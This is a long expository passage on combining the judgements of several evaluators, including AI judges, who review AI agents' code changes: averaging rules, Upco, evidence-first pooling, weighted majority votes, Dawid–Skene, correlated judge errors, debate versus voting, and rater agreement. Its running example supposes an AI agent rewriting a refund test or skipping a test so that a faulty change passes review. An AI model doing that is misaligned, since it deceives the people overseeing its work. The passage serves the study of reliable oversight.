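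Pettigrew and Weisberg also describe a problem for an overseer who plans to average. Suppose the manager would adopt Ruth's or Owen's credence on hearing only that one, and the midpoint on hearing both. The statistician Philip Dawid and colleagues showed that this plan is coherent only if the manager is certain that Ruth and Owen will never differ.

Suppose the manager hears Ruth say 0.8, adopts 0.8, and plans to move to the midpoint between her figure and Owen's after hearing him. The manager must expect that midpoint to be 0.8 on average, because otherwise the manager should move already. So the manager must also expect Owen's figure to be 0.8 on average. The same holds for any figure Ruth might give and, if Owen speaks first, for any figure he might give. Each figure must then be the best forecast of the other, which is possible only if the two are always equal. Upco, with the shared prior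 divided out, avoids this problem because its result need not lie between the two verdicts.

The choice of hypothesis matters too. In another of Pettigrew and Weisberg's examples, two friends each toss the same coin 20 times, and one sees 5 heads while the other sees 15. Each friend then assigns a credence to every possible bias of the coin. Averaging their credences produces a curve with two humps, which suggests that the coin strongly favours one side or the other. Applying Upco to every possible bias gives the same curve as 20 heads in 40 tosses, with its peak at a fair coin.

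But Upco fails if the friends apply it to the next toss, because their evidence bears on that toss only through the coin's bias. In an example from Babic and colleagues, two people have each drawn about 1,000 balls from an urn and found about 100 white ones, so each gives the next ball a 10% chance of being white. Together they have seen about 200 white balls in 2,000 draws, which is still 10%, but applying Upco to their two estimates gives about 1%.

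### Pooling evidence before credences

Babic and colleagues propose to avoid such errors by combining the evidence first and then working out the group's credence from it. In their main example, Ahmed has seen 100 tosses of a coin, 30 of them heads, and Beatrice has seen 10 tosses, 3 of them heads. Both estimate the chance of heads at 0.3, so the average of their estimates is also 0.3, but this average does not show how much evidence the group has.

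If Ahmed and Beatrice saw no tosses in common, the group has seen 33 heads in 110 tosses. If Ahmed saw all ten of Beatrice's tosses, hers add no new evidence, and the group has seen 30 heads in 100. In general, the group's count of heads is the sum of their two counts minus the heads they both saw, and the same goes for tails. Any prior they share also counts only once.

Both totals give 0.3, but partial overlap can change the estimate as well. If the only tosses they shared were Beatrice's three heads, the group would have 30 heads in 107 tosses, or 0.28. If they shared only her seven tails, it would have 33 in 103, or 0.32.

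The amount of evidence behind an estimate also determines how far new evidence should move it, a property that Babic and colleagues call resilience. If the next ten tosses all land heads, someone who has seen 30 heads in 100 tosses should move from 0.3 to 0.36 (40 in 110), while someone who has seen 3 in 10 should move from 0.3 to 0.65 (13 in 20). An overseer who records only "0.3" can't tell which adjustment to make.

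Babic and colleagues work through an example in which Ahmed and Beatrice have different credences about whether to hire someone who develops television series. Ahmed knows eight of the candidate's shows, six of which succeeded, and Beatrice knows eight, two of which succeeded. Company policy is to start by treating every success rate as equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each person's data. Ahmed's estimate is therefore 7/10 and Beatrice's is 3/10.

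They then list the shows and find that two failures appear on both lists. Together they know of 14 different shows, eight successes and six failures. Adding the imaginary pair once gives 9/16, or about 0.56. The simple average of 0.5 was too low because it counted the two shared failures twice.

When nobody can list the evidence, for example because the experts are no longer available, the method offers limits on the group's estimate. Assume that two people have equally large bodies of evidence and that p is the lower estimate and q the higher. Then the group's estimate should lie between

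q/(2 − p) and (p + q)/(1 + q)

The lower limit applies when both people have seen all the successes in the evidence of the person with the lower estimate, but only she has seen the failures in it. The upper limit applies when both have seen all the failures in the evidence of the person with the higher estimate, but only he has seen the successes in it. For estimates of 0.2 and 0.8, the limits are about 0.44 and 0.56, but they would be different if one person had much more evidence.

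These limits suit questions about a rate, such as how often changes with rewritten tests prove safe. Under these limits, two estimates of 0.8 cannot justify an estimate above about 0.89. But a single change is either safe or unsafe, and we saw that two credences of 0.8 can combine to give 0.94 when they rest on separate evidence about that change.

The evidence-first method also assumes that people who have the same evidence will draw the same conclusion from it. When Ruth and Owen have read the same log and disagree about what it shows, subtracting the overlap leaves one log but doesn't settle how to read it. Eder proposes that groups pool their evidence in one step and their reasoning commitments, or standards for reading it, in another. This at least separates disagreements about how to read the log from differences in what people have seen.

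### When the order of events changes the result

Another fault of arithmetic averaging is that the result can depend on when people do it. Weber (2021), in *Conciliatory Views on Peer Disagreement and the Order of Evidence Acquisition*, gives an example with two detectives, Richard and Siena, who are considering whether the butler committed a murder and whether the gardener saw him in the billiard room just before it. Richard gives the sighting a probability of 1/2 and Siena gives it 1/3. Both give a probability of 1/4 to both claims being true.

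They then learn that the gardener did see him. Richard's credence in the butler's guilt becomes (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2, and Siena's becomes (1/4)/(1/3) = 3/4. If they average now, they get 5/8. If they had instead averaged before talking to the gardener, their shared probability would have been 5/12 for the sighting and 1/4 for guilt together with the sighting. After learning of the sighting, their shared credence in guilt would have been (1/4)/(5/12) = 3/5.

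The difference arises because averaging first gives more weight to whoever better predicted the new evidence. Richard thought the sighting more likely than Siena did, in the ratio 3 to 2, so his updated probability of 1/2 gets a weight of 3/5 and her 3/4 gets 2/5. The result is 3/5 × 1/2 + 2/5 × 3/4 = 3/5. Averaging last ignores their predictions and gives both updated probabilities equal weight.

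Weber recommends that the detectives interview the gardener separately before they exchange views, since they will then learn how each of them interprets the new testimony as well as the old evidence. But he thinks mere calculations should wait until after the exchange. Suppose Richard gives each of two unrelated claims a credence of 3/4, and Siena gives each 1/4. If they average first, they both have a credence of 1/2 in each claim, and so 1/4 in both being true. If each first calculates the credence that both are true, they get 9/16 and 1/16, which average 5/16, but credences of 1/2 in two unrelated claims require 1/4.

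To compare the three formulas, suppose Ruth puts the probability of safety at 0.8 and Owen puts it at 0.2 when results from a second test run arrive, and both accept that these triple the odds.

| Rule | Pool, then learn the result | Each learns the result, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic average | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Geometric average of odds | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Upco | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Upco, with the shared result divided out | 0.75 | 0.75 |

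Geometric averaging avoids the problem when everyone agrees on the Bayes factor of the new evidence. Upco gives 0.90 in the second column because both reviewers have already tripled their odds, so the test run counts twice. Easwaran and colleagues prove that order does not affect Upco if only the person pooling learns the new evidence, and they divide out evidence that everyone has learned. Babic and colleagues prove that the evidence-first method gives the same result in either order, provided people subtract the overlap. This is because the method only adds up observations.

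The result of averaging can also depend on the order in which someone meets other people. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, someone at 0.3 meets peers at 0.5 and 0.8, splitting the difference each time. She ends at 0.6 if she meets the peer at 0.8 last and at 0.525 if she meets that peer first. Averaging all three figures at once would give 0.533. Geometric averaging done one person at a time has the same fault, because the last person always gets half the weight. Upco gives the same result in any order because it combines the figures by multiplication.

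But even Upco gives the wrong result when people have already updated on one another's opinions. Easwaran and colleagues describe a person who assigns a probability of 0.8 and consults two peers, both at 0.6. Upco gives 0.9. If the peers have already met and used Upco themselves, both will be at 0.69, and consulting both gives 0.95 because each peer's opinion now counts twice. Raising each peer's odds to the power 1/2 brings the result back to 0.9. Similarly, five partly dependent verdicts that are worth about three independent ones could each have an exponent of 3/5. Easwaran and colleagues leave open whether any simple formula handles such correlations in general. A release manager can avoid part of the problem by collecting verdicts before the reviewers confer.

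### Majority votes

Often an overseer has only yes-or-no verdicts. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how accurate a majority vote would be if voters made their mistakes independently. Suppose three reviewers are each right 70% of the time. The probability that all three are right is 0.7³ = 0.343, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right with probability

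0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If five reviewers judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority verdict is right 83.7% of the time, and this figure approaches 100% as the number of reviewers grows. If each is right less than half the time, adding reviewers makes the majority verdict less accurate. With three reviewers who are each right 40% of the time, it is right only 35.2% of the time.

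The 78.4% is an average over unanimous and split votes, so an overseer who sees the count can estimate a verdict's reliability more precisely. If safe and unsafe changes are equally common and reviewers err equally often on both, a unanimous verdict is right with probability 0.343/(0.343 + 0.027), or about 93%. A 2–1 verdict is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single reviewer's, because two opposing votes cancel out and leave one.

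Easwaran and colleagues point out that under these conditions the margin in votes matters, not the proportion. If jurors are each 80% reliable, ten unanimous votes provide exactly as much support as 1,010 votes against 1,000. Upco gives this result if each vote is treated as a credence of 0.8 or 0.2. Averaging instead gives 0.8 for the first jury and just over 0.5 for the second.

When reviewers differ in accuracy, the better ones should have more influence. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) gives the best rule, which Nitzan and Paroush published in 1982. If voters err independently and voter i is right with known probability pᵢ, that voter's weight should be

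wᵢ = log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))

and the side with the larger total weight wins. With natural logarithms, a reviewer at 0.9 has a weight of about 2.20 and a reviewer at 0.6 has about 0.41, so the first outweighs two of the second. It would take six reviewers at 0.6 to outvote the one at 0.9.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying odds, so this is Upco with each reviewer's accuracy in place of her stated credence. The reviewer with accuracy 0.9 contributes odds of 9 to her side, and her two opponents contribute 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to theirs. The odds that she is right are 9/2.25 = 4, a probability of 80%.

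### Estimating accuracy without knowing the answers

Those weights require the reviewers' accuracies, and a company may not know which of its past changes were really safe. In 1979 Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates the reviewers' accuracies and the correct answers together. As *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) describes it, the calculation usually starts by treating the majority verdict as correct. It then goes through these steps:

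1. Use the current answers to estimate how often each reviewer errs.
2. Use those error rates to recalculate how likely each answer is to be correct.
3. Repeat both steps until the figures stop changing.

A reviewer may be better at recognising safe changes than unsafe ones, so the method estimates her accuracy for each separately. *SkillAggregation* (2024) sets out this yes-or-no version for AI judges. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose instead that each reviewer has one accuracy for both kinds of change and that the two kinds are equally common. Reviewers A, B and C vote on 100 changes, with these results:

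| Who dissents from the majority | Number of changes | Chance that the majority is right, first pass | After the figures settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| C | 25 | 98.3% | 99.3% |
| B | 10 | 86.4% | 95.7% |
| A | 5 | 58.7% | 20.7% |

At first A agrees with the supposed answers on 95 changes, B on 90 and C on 75. When A dissents, B and C have combined odds of 9 × 3 = 27 against A's 19, so the majority is only slightly more likely to be right than A. Those five answers are therefore doubtful, which raises A's estimated accuracy and lowers B's and C's. The estimates settle at about 98% for A, 86% for B and 71% for C. On these estimates, A is probably right in the five cases where B and C outvoted A.

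The method can estimate reviewers' accuracy without an answer key because good reviewers agree with each other more often than poor ones do. It relies on the assumption that most reviewers are better than chance, because the same votes would also fit a panel that was usually wrong if every correct answer were reversed. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proves that, when the model is correct, the method's error rate is exponentially small and its estimates of reviewers' ability are accurate.

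The model makes other assumptions that may fail. One, stated in *Online Crowdsourcing* (2015), is that a worker is equally likely to mislabel any item in a given class. In code review, this would mean that an obscure fault is no harder to catch than an obvious one. *AGORA* (2026), which proposes another way of combining AI judges' verdicts, points out that the model is also wrong when quality varies continuously, because it sorts items into separate classes. This would matter if reviewers rated how good a change is instead of approving or rejecting it.

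### What shared errors do to a vote

Condorcet's calculation, log-odds weights and Dawid–Skene all assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. If three reviewers are each right 70% of the time but always make the same mistakes, their majority is also right 70% of the time, rather than the 78.4% expected if their mistakes were independent. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* gives the example of an election in which every voter receives the same signal. The probability that the better candidate wins is then the probability that the signal is correct, however many people vote.

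Weighting verdicts by the log-odds of each reviewer's accuracy can make the result worse when reviewers share errors. Six reviewers with accuracy 0.6 should outvote one with accuracy 0.9 if their errors are independent. But if the six are copies of one AI model that always give the same verdict, they provide only as much evidence as one such reviewer, and the verdict of the reviewer with accuracy 0.9 should win.

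Dawid–Skene can also overrate reviewers who share errors. Suppose A, B and C are each right on 80 of 100 changes, but C is a copy of B. If A's errors are unrelated to B's, A agrees with them on about 68 changes. B and C always form the majority, so the first pass scores them at 100% and A at 68%. Since B and C now appear never to err, the second pass changes nothing, and the panel's estimated accuracy stays at 100% when its actual accuracy is 80%.

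No formula could find the mistake from these votes alone, because they would look exactly the same if B and C really were perfect and A were right 68% of the time.

Real AI judges overlap less completely than this, but still a great deal. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often language models make the same errors when judging the same items. It took the best judge from each of seven model families and estimated that their seven votes carried as much information as 1.93 independent ones. The best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Models from the same family shared errors only slightly more than models from different families, and the three most similar pairs all came from different families. A company therefore cannot assume that its AI reviewers are independent just because they come from different developers.

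The paper also compared majority voting with Dawid–Skene and two kinds of weighted vote. On three of the four datasets, the best single judge was more accurate than every combination. On the fourth, Dawid–Skene did worse than majority voting. The paper attributes this to high correlation between the judges, which distorted Dawid–Skene's estimates of their error rates.

Identifying the best judge takes some items with known answers. The release manager could use the same items to measure how often reviewers are wrong together. If A and B are each wrong on 20 of 100 checked changes and their errors are unrelated, they should both be wrong on about four. If they are both wrong on 15, the manager should treat their agreement as little better than one verdict.

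## Whether evaluators should discuss the evidence before they vote

When most reviewers have made the same mistake, a vote will not correct it. Someone has to re-examine the evidence, and the reviewers could do that together. But during the discussion, a forceful reviewer may lead the others into a mistake they would have avoided alone.

Suppose a third reviewer, Priya, joins Ruth and Owen. The release manager could collect three separate verdicts and count them, or show the reviewers one another's verdicts, without reasons, and then ask for final ones. Or the three could reread the log together, each explaining how they interpret it.

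### What each procedure can correct

Three independent reviewers who are each right 70% of the time split in 63% of cases, and those are the cases they would discuss. In another 34.3% they are all right. If x is the proportion of splits in which the right side persuades the other, the panel's accuracy after discussion is

0.343 + 0.63 × x

Voting without discussion is as accurate as discussion with x = 0.7, which gives the 78.4% calculated earlier. The panel is right 97.3% of the time if a reviewer who is right can always show the others why (x = 1), and 34.3% of the time if the wrong side always persuades the others (x = 0). Discussion is therefore more accurate than voting only if the right side wins more than 70% of the arguments.

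The procedures also differ in what they do to shared mistakes:

| Procedure | One reviewer is wrong | Two make the same mistake | All three make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate verdicts, then a vote | The others outvote her | The mistake wins | The mistake wins |
| Verdicts shown without reasons | She may give way | The reviewer who is right may give way | Agreement makes everyone more confident |
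| Joint re-examination | The others may show her the mistake | The reviewer who is right may show them the mistake | The mistake survives unless rereading exposes it |

### Specialists grading eye photographs

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared a vote with adjudication, which means settling disputed items by re-examining the evidence. Three retina specialists each graded 1,958 photographs alone, on a five-point scale, for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. They then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus.

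Judged by that consensus, the individual specialists had detected between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases that were moderate or worse. A majority vote of their separate grades detected 88.1%, missing 11.9% of the cases that the specialists recognised after discussion.

Krause and colleagues also compared the consensus with a majority vote of three general ophthalmologists, and a specialist looked for the cause of each discrepancy. The most common causes were tiny bulges in blood vessels that the ophthalmologists had missed (36%) and image artefacts (20%), which can come from dust or a flaw in the lens. One person can point out such mistakes to another. The specialists also found that they had been drawing the boundaries between grades differently, and many of their disputes ended once they agreed on more precise definitions.

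But the specialists' own consensus was used as the correct answer. The 11.9% measures how often discussion changed the result, and it would be the same if one specialist had talked the others into seeing disease that wasn't there. The specialists also discussed only disputed photographs, so if all three had given a photograph the same wrong grade, nobody corrected it.

### Workers who exchange arguments

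Experiments on questions with known answers can show whether discussion makes people more accurate. In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked online workers whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a certain place. Some of the rules are not obvious. For example, a national official counts as having lived in the country, but someone who works in a city does not count as having lived there. Each worker gave an answer, and some also wrote down their reasons. If someone else had already argued for the opposite answer, the worker read that argument and could change their answer.

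On 20 difficult sentences, with the same budget for each method, a majority vote was right 58% of the time, a method based on Dawid–Skene 64%, and the exchange of arguments 84%. Hiring more voters soon stopped helping, because on many of these sentences most workers made the same mistake. The researchers had picked the sentences for their difficulty, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary ones.

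Writing down reasons may help even before anyone else reads them. In a separate experiment, workers who only gave answers were right 59% of the time, while those who also had to justify their answers were right 66% of the time before they saw an opposing argument and 71% afterwards. Drapeau and colleagues could not rule out that the extra work had deterred some of the less careful workers.

In an early prototype, almost as many workers switched from a right answer to a wrong one because of a bad argument as switched from wrong to right because of a good one. The researchers then kept only workers who had written relatively complex justifications on practice questions, and the 84% figure depends on this filter. The filter hardly changed the accuracy of first answers but raised accuracy after reconsideration, which suggests that it selected people who were better at judging arguments.

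More persuasive arguments did not make workers more discerning either. When the researchers wrote the arguments, workers changed 46% of their answers, compared with 20% when other workers wrote them. The share of changes that ended in the right answer did not differ significantly.

Those workers could not reply to the arguments they read. In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) paired workers who disagreed and let them argue by chat. On 23 questions of the same kind, discussion raised the average worker's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for reading a single argument. In a word puzzle with seven to ten possible answers, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. The samples were small, and the word puzzle had only 12 participants and no comparison group.

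In a discussion, a reply can address the particular mistake someone has made. For instance, one worker pointed out that Louisiana is not a country, so a different rule applied. Chen and colleagues read the transcripts of the discussions about where people had lived and judged that 79% of changed answers came from an argument and 18% from learning a rule of the task. But each discussion took an average of 225 seconds of a worker's time, compared with 14 seconds for reading one argument. A company would therefore want to save discussion for disputed changes where a mistake would be expensive.

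### Whether people follow arguments or confidence

If Owen changes his mind after talking to Ruth, she may have had the better argument or sounded more confident. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tried to separate these two effects with a puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person?

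The answer is yes, a married person is looking at an unmarried one. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is not. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. Most people say that nobody can tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

Students worked on the puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. Of the 87 students in the analysis, 22% were right alone and 63% were right after discussion. All 11 groups that began with at least one correct member reached the right answer. In five of them, a single student persuaded the others, who had all agreed on the wrong answer. In four of the 11, the most confident member had begun with a wrong answer. Of the 11 groups that began with no correct member, three worked out the answer together and eight never did.

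In another experiment, Trouche and colleagues removed tone of voice by giving people a stranger's written argument. Of 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer, 39% switched after reading an argument for the right one, and the most confident were no less likely to switch than the rest. None of the 19 people who had the right answer switched after reading an argument for the wrong one.

On other tasks, people can still follow the more confident person even when that person is wrong. In an earlier experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek, which Trouche and colleagues describe, pairs of people solved easy mathematics problems. All 24 pairs in which the more confident person was right adopted that person's answer, but so did seven of the 12 pairs in which the more confident person was wrong. Other research found that people who alone have the right answer sometimes keep it to themselves if they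 are unsure of it.

One likely reason for the difference is that Trouche and colleagues counted an answer as right only if the person could justify it, so everyone they counted as right had a proof. Owen can prove to Ruth that the agent skipped a test by pointing to the line in the log, but he has no such proof that a rewritten test is a bad sign. On that question, the more confident reviewer is therefore more likely to prevail without being right.

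The psychologist Hugo Mercier attributes the success of groups to a difference in how people produce and evaluate arguments. People tend to look for reasons that support their own side but are more demanding about reasons from others, so a group whose members disagree does more evaluating. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* adds that members need a common incentive. Three reviewers who all want to keep bad code out of the payment system meet that condition better than three who are each defending a reputation.

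People may hold too few discussions because they expect too little from them. *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, by Mercier, Trouche and colleagues, reports six studies in which people predicted how well individuals and groups would do on a standard logic problem. Most people, including specialists, underestimated the benefit of discussion.

### Seeing verdicts without reasons

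A manager might show reviewers only one another's verdicts to save time. *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, 2017) compared this approach with discussion among 226 students in 12 classes, using the puzzle about Linda and another about the price of a ball. Students in six classes could talk to their neighbours, while those in the other six could only look at their neighbours' answers.

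In the classes that talked, the right answer spread quickly, in one case from two students to a class of 14. In the silent classes, students improved no faster than they had while working alone. But in one class that talked, nobody had the right answer when the discussion began, and nobody had it at the end.

In a follow-up online experiment, Claidière and colleagues told some people who had got the Linda puzzle wrong that 45 of 50 earlier participants had chosen the right answer. None of them changed their minds. When people also read an argument for each answer, 62% switched if the majority was right and 47% if the majority was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance.

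Forty-five opposing answers out of 50 should usually count for something, even to someone who discounts the majority because they suspect that most people might fall for a trick question. On the Equal Weight View, those answers should count for a great deal. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study likewise gave too little weight to the AI's predictions. A manager who wants the reviewers' verdicts to have equal weight would be safer calculating the result than showing each reviewer the others' figures and expecting them to compromise.

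Authority had more influence than numbers. When the experimenters told people which answer was correct, 39% of those who had been wrong accepted it, and 78% did when the experimenters added an argument. Only seven of the 22 people who accepted the answer on authority alone could then justify it properly, compared with 25 of the 40 who had also read the argument.

Visible disagreement can also create pressure to conform. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) describes research in which highlighting a group's disagreements led members to align their opinions, sometimes because they truly agreed and sometimes to appease the others. It also cites a study in which jurors who had to reach a unanimous verdict changed their minds more often and were more confident in the result. An overseer should therefore ask whether the members of a unanimous, confident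 panel had to agree.

Showing reviewers each other's verdicts without the reasons is therefore of little use. It doesn't help reviewers who ignore the verdicts, and those who follow them give up the independence that makes a vote useful and still don't learn which line of the log they misread.

### Disagreements that survive long discussion

People sometimes still disagree after discussing the evidence at length. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 generalist forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about how much danger AI poses to humanity over the next century. They exchanged extensive information and arguments, but neither side moved far towards the other's view.

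If missing information had been the main cause of the disagreement, the exchange should have narrowed it more. Different starting assumptions, or different standards for what counts as evidence of danger, are likelier causes. People with different priors can share all their evidence and still disagree, so the result doesn't show that anyone was stubborn. It also doesn't show who should have changed their forecast, because nobody can yet check a forecast about the next century.

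Discussion can still be useful when neither side persuades the other. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers with opposing views work together to test their disagreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* reports a survey of scholars who had completed one.

The most common outcome in that 2026 survey was a deeper understanding of the problem, without a clear winner. The survey did not include collaborations that broke down, so it may make the method look better than it is.

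Ruth and Owen could gain something similar. They might end their discussion at 0.8 and 0.2 but agree that the agent rewrote the test for refunds, and that they differ only about how often agents do this to hide a fault. The company can then look up past cases, which will also help with the next rewritten test.

### Debate and voting among language models

AI reviewers can also debate before they vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, gave questions from seven benchmarks to five copies of a language model. The copies answered separately, then read one another's responses and answered again, for up to five rounds. The researchers tried several arrangements, which differed in which copies could read which responses. These are the average scores for two models:

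| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72% | 62% |
| Debate, in the best arrangement | 74% | 70% |
| Majority vote without debate | 77% | 72% |

Debate sometimes made the evaluators much less accurate. On arithmetic, a vote among the Qwen copies was right 99% of the time without debate, but 76% of the time after two rounds in which every copy read all the others' responses.

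Choi and colleagues explain the general result with a model that works like drawing balls from an urn. Suppose a copy's belief is an urn with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. It hears an answer from an identical copy, which is right with probability 0.6, and adds a ball for that answer. The right answer's share becomes 7/11 or 6/11, and on average it is

0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6

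The average has not changed, and further rounds will not change it. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. Debate can bring the copies into agreement, but how likely it is to strengthen a mistake depends on where they started. A vote can instead turn a small advantage for the right answer into a large one.

In this model, a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one, so the model fits an exchange of verdicts better than an exchange of reasons. When students discussed the Linda problem, those with the right answer had better arguments and tended to persuade the others. The language models' average accuracy barely changed from round to round, which suggests that they gained little from one another's reasoning.

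When the researchers used the answer key to stop copies from abandoning right answers, debate easily beat voting. Nobody has an answer key in practice, so they also tried having each copy keep its answer if it matched the majority's, or adopt the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both changes improved debate, but on average neither beat a simple vote.

Debate did slightly better than voting in one test where the copies had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, scoring about 84% on medical questions compared with 82%. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) compared ways of reaching a decision within a debate and found that consensus improved results by 2.8% on knowledge tasks, while voting improved them by 13.2% on reasoning tasks. *Debate or Vote* used small models from 2024, and current models may be better at recognising a sound argument. A company can find out by running both procedures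 on past changes whose outcomes it knows.

### Simulated scientists who compromise or stand firm

If everyone compromises, a group may stop investigating an idea that is unpopular but correct. To study this, Justin, Šešelja and colleagues, in *The Mix Matters*, simulated scientists choosing between two theories, represented as slot machines that pay out 50.1% and 50% of the time. In each round, every scientist tests one machine 1,000 times and shares the results. Conciliatory scientists then average their credences with the others', while steadfast ones do not.

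If scientists always test the machine they think is better, steadfast groups settle on the better machine more often than conciliatory groups do. Conciliatory scientists end each round with the same opinion, so they all test the same machine. A few unlucky early results can make the whole group give up on the better machine, and nobody then collects the data that would correct the mistake.

But conciliatory groups do as well as steadfast ones if each scientist has a 0.5% chance in every round of testing the machine she thinks is worse. It also helps if scientists wait 50 rounds before leaving a machine that has started to look worse. Conciliatory groups of ten then succeed 93.1% of the time and steadfast ones 95.7%.

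In an earlier simulation by the philosopher Igor Douven, scientists who kept their own views when others disagreed got fairly close to the truth quickly, while those who compromised took longer but got closer. Justin and colleagues object that Douven's scientists give too much weight to recent evidence and all gather information in the same way. The simulation therefore cannot separate the effect of what scientists believe from that of what they investigate.

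Code reviewers do not run thousands of rounds of tests to find a difference of a tenth of a percentage point, so we can learn little about code review from these success rates. But reviewers can also separate what they believe from what they investigate. Ruth and Owen could both move to 0.5 and still divide the work. Owen could test refunds, where he suspects a fault, and Ruth could test the behaviour the change was meant to fix.

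### In what order to vote and discuss

None of these experiments tested a complete procedure against all the alternatives, but together they support this order:

1. Each evaluator reads the evidence alone and records a verdict, the reasons for it and the passages it depends on.
2. The overseer compares the verdicts, sends disputed items for discussion and has someone recheck a sample of the unanimous ones.
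3. The evaluators exchange reasons and reply to one another.
4. Each privately records a final verdict and says what, if anything, changed it. They may say that the dispute cannot be resolved.
5. If they still disagree, the overseer applies a pooling rule or asks an evaluator who has not seen the discussion.

Recording verdicts before discussion preserves whatever independence the evaluators had, and having to give reasons may make them more accurate even before they talk. The second step includes a recheck because evaluators who make the same mistake have no disagreement to discuss.

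Schaekermann and colleagues used a similar procedure with online workers. Each worker classified texts alone and highlighted the evidence. Groups of three, each with one dissenter, then discussed disputed texts in writing under pseudonyms. Afterwards, each worker chose a final answer or "irresolvable" without seeing the others' final choices. Whether a group could resolve a dispute depended partly on its cause and on the quality of the discussion. The workers could see a summary of the votes during the discussion. A company worried about conformity could leave this summary out.

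The overseer should keep the reviewers' verdicts from before and after discussion. If the reviewers split 2–1 and then agree after talking, the 93% accuracy of a unanimous independent panel does not apply, because their final verdicts are not independent. A better guide is how often the panel has correctly predicted a change's outcome after reaching agreement this way.

### Telling persuasion by evidence from pressure

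Suppose Owen begins at 0.2, talks to Ruth and ends at 0.8. The manager can ask him which part of the file changed his mind. In the written-argument experiment by Trouche and colleagues, 62 of the 65 people who switched to the right answer could explain why it was right, compared with seven of 22 who had accepted an answer on authority. Owen's explanation would not prove that the evidence persuaded him, since he could be repeating what Ruth told him.

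Understanding is harder to fake on a new case. After the group discussions about Linda, the students each tried two similar puzzles alone. The correct answer to one was "cannot be determined", so anyone who had only learned to say yes would get it wrong. Although 63% had ended the discussion with the right answer, only 39% solved both new puzzles. The manager could likewise give Owen a log in which a rewritten test hides a known fault. If he approves that change too, he has probably learned Ruth's conclusion without learning how to tell a harmless rewrite from a dangerous one.

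The manager can also use the company's records to check whether Owen gives way to evidence or to Ruth. Suppose they have had 40 disputes whose outcomes are now known, and each was right in 20. If Owen gave way in 18 of the disputes in which Ruth was right and in only three of those in which she was wrong, his giving way favours her answer by a Bayes factor of (18/20)/(3/20) = 6. If he gave way in 18 of the first group and 17 of the second, the Bayes factor is about 1.06, and the manager learns almost nothing from Owen's giving way.

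## Settling disagreements between human evaluators of AI outputs

A manager can give one reviewer a new log to see what he has learned, but a team that grades thousands of AI outputs needs a routine. In a sensible routine, each person separately records a verdict and the evidence for it, and someone then sorts the disputes by cause. The team settles the disputes that evidence can resolve, keeps the spread of opinion on the rest, and records how it reached each result. Researchers usually call these evaluators raters or annotators, and their verdicts labels.

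### How often experts disagree about AI answers

HealthBench is a test of medical AI in which physicians judge whether an answer meets a stated criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. Physicians who applied the same criterion to the same answer disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

Finer scales produce more disagreement. Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, had 15 clinicians rate 250 outputs, most of them by AI, on qualities such as accuracy, safety and empathy. Pairs of clinicians chose the same point on a four-point scale between 30.8% and 53.4% of the time, but agreed on whether the rating should be favourable between 59.3% and 79.6% of the time.

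In *Reproducible Generative AI Evaluation for Healthcare*, pairs of clinicians reached consensus in 60.6% of evaluations, and a third reviewer settled the rest. Still, 95.5% of the AI's answers were rated correct, so clinicians can disagree often even when most answers are correct.

Harsh graders caused little of the disagreement between physicians in HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, and the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Differences in general leniency between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case, how individual physicians reacted to it, and chance.

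### Agreement beyond chance

Percentages like these are hard to interpret without knowing how often raters would agree by chance. Suppose Ruth and Owen review the same 100 changes. They both approve 85 and both reject 5. Ruth alone approves another 5, and Owen alone approves the last 5, so they agree on 90%.

But each of them approves 90 of the 100. If each had approved 90% at random, both would have approved 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the changes, and both would have rejected 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They would have agreed on 82% without reading anything. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

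kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

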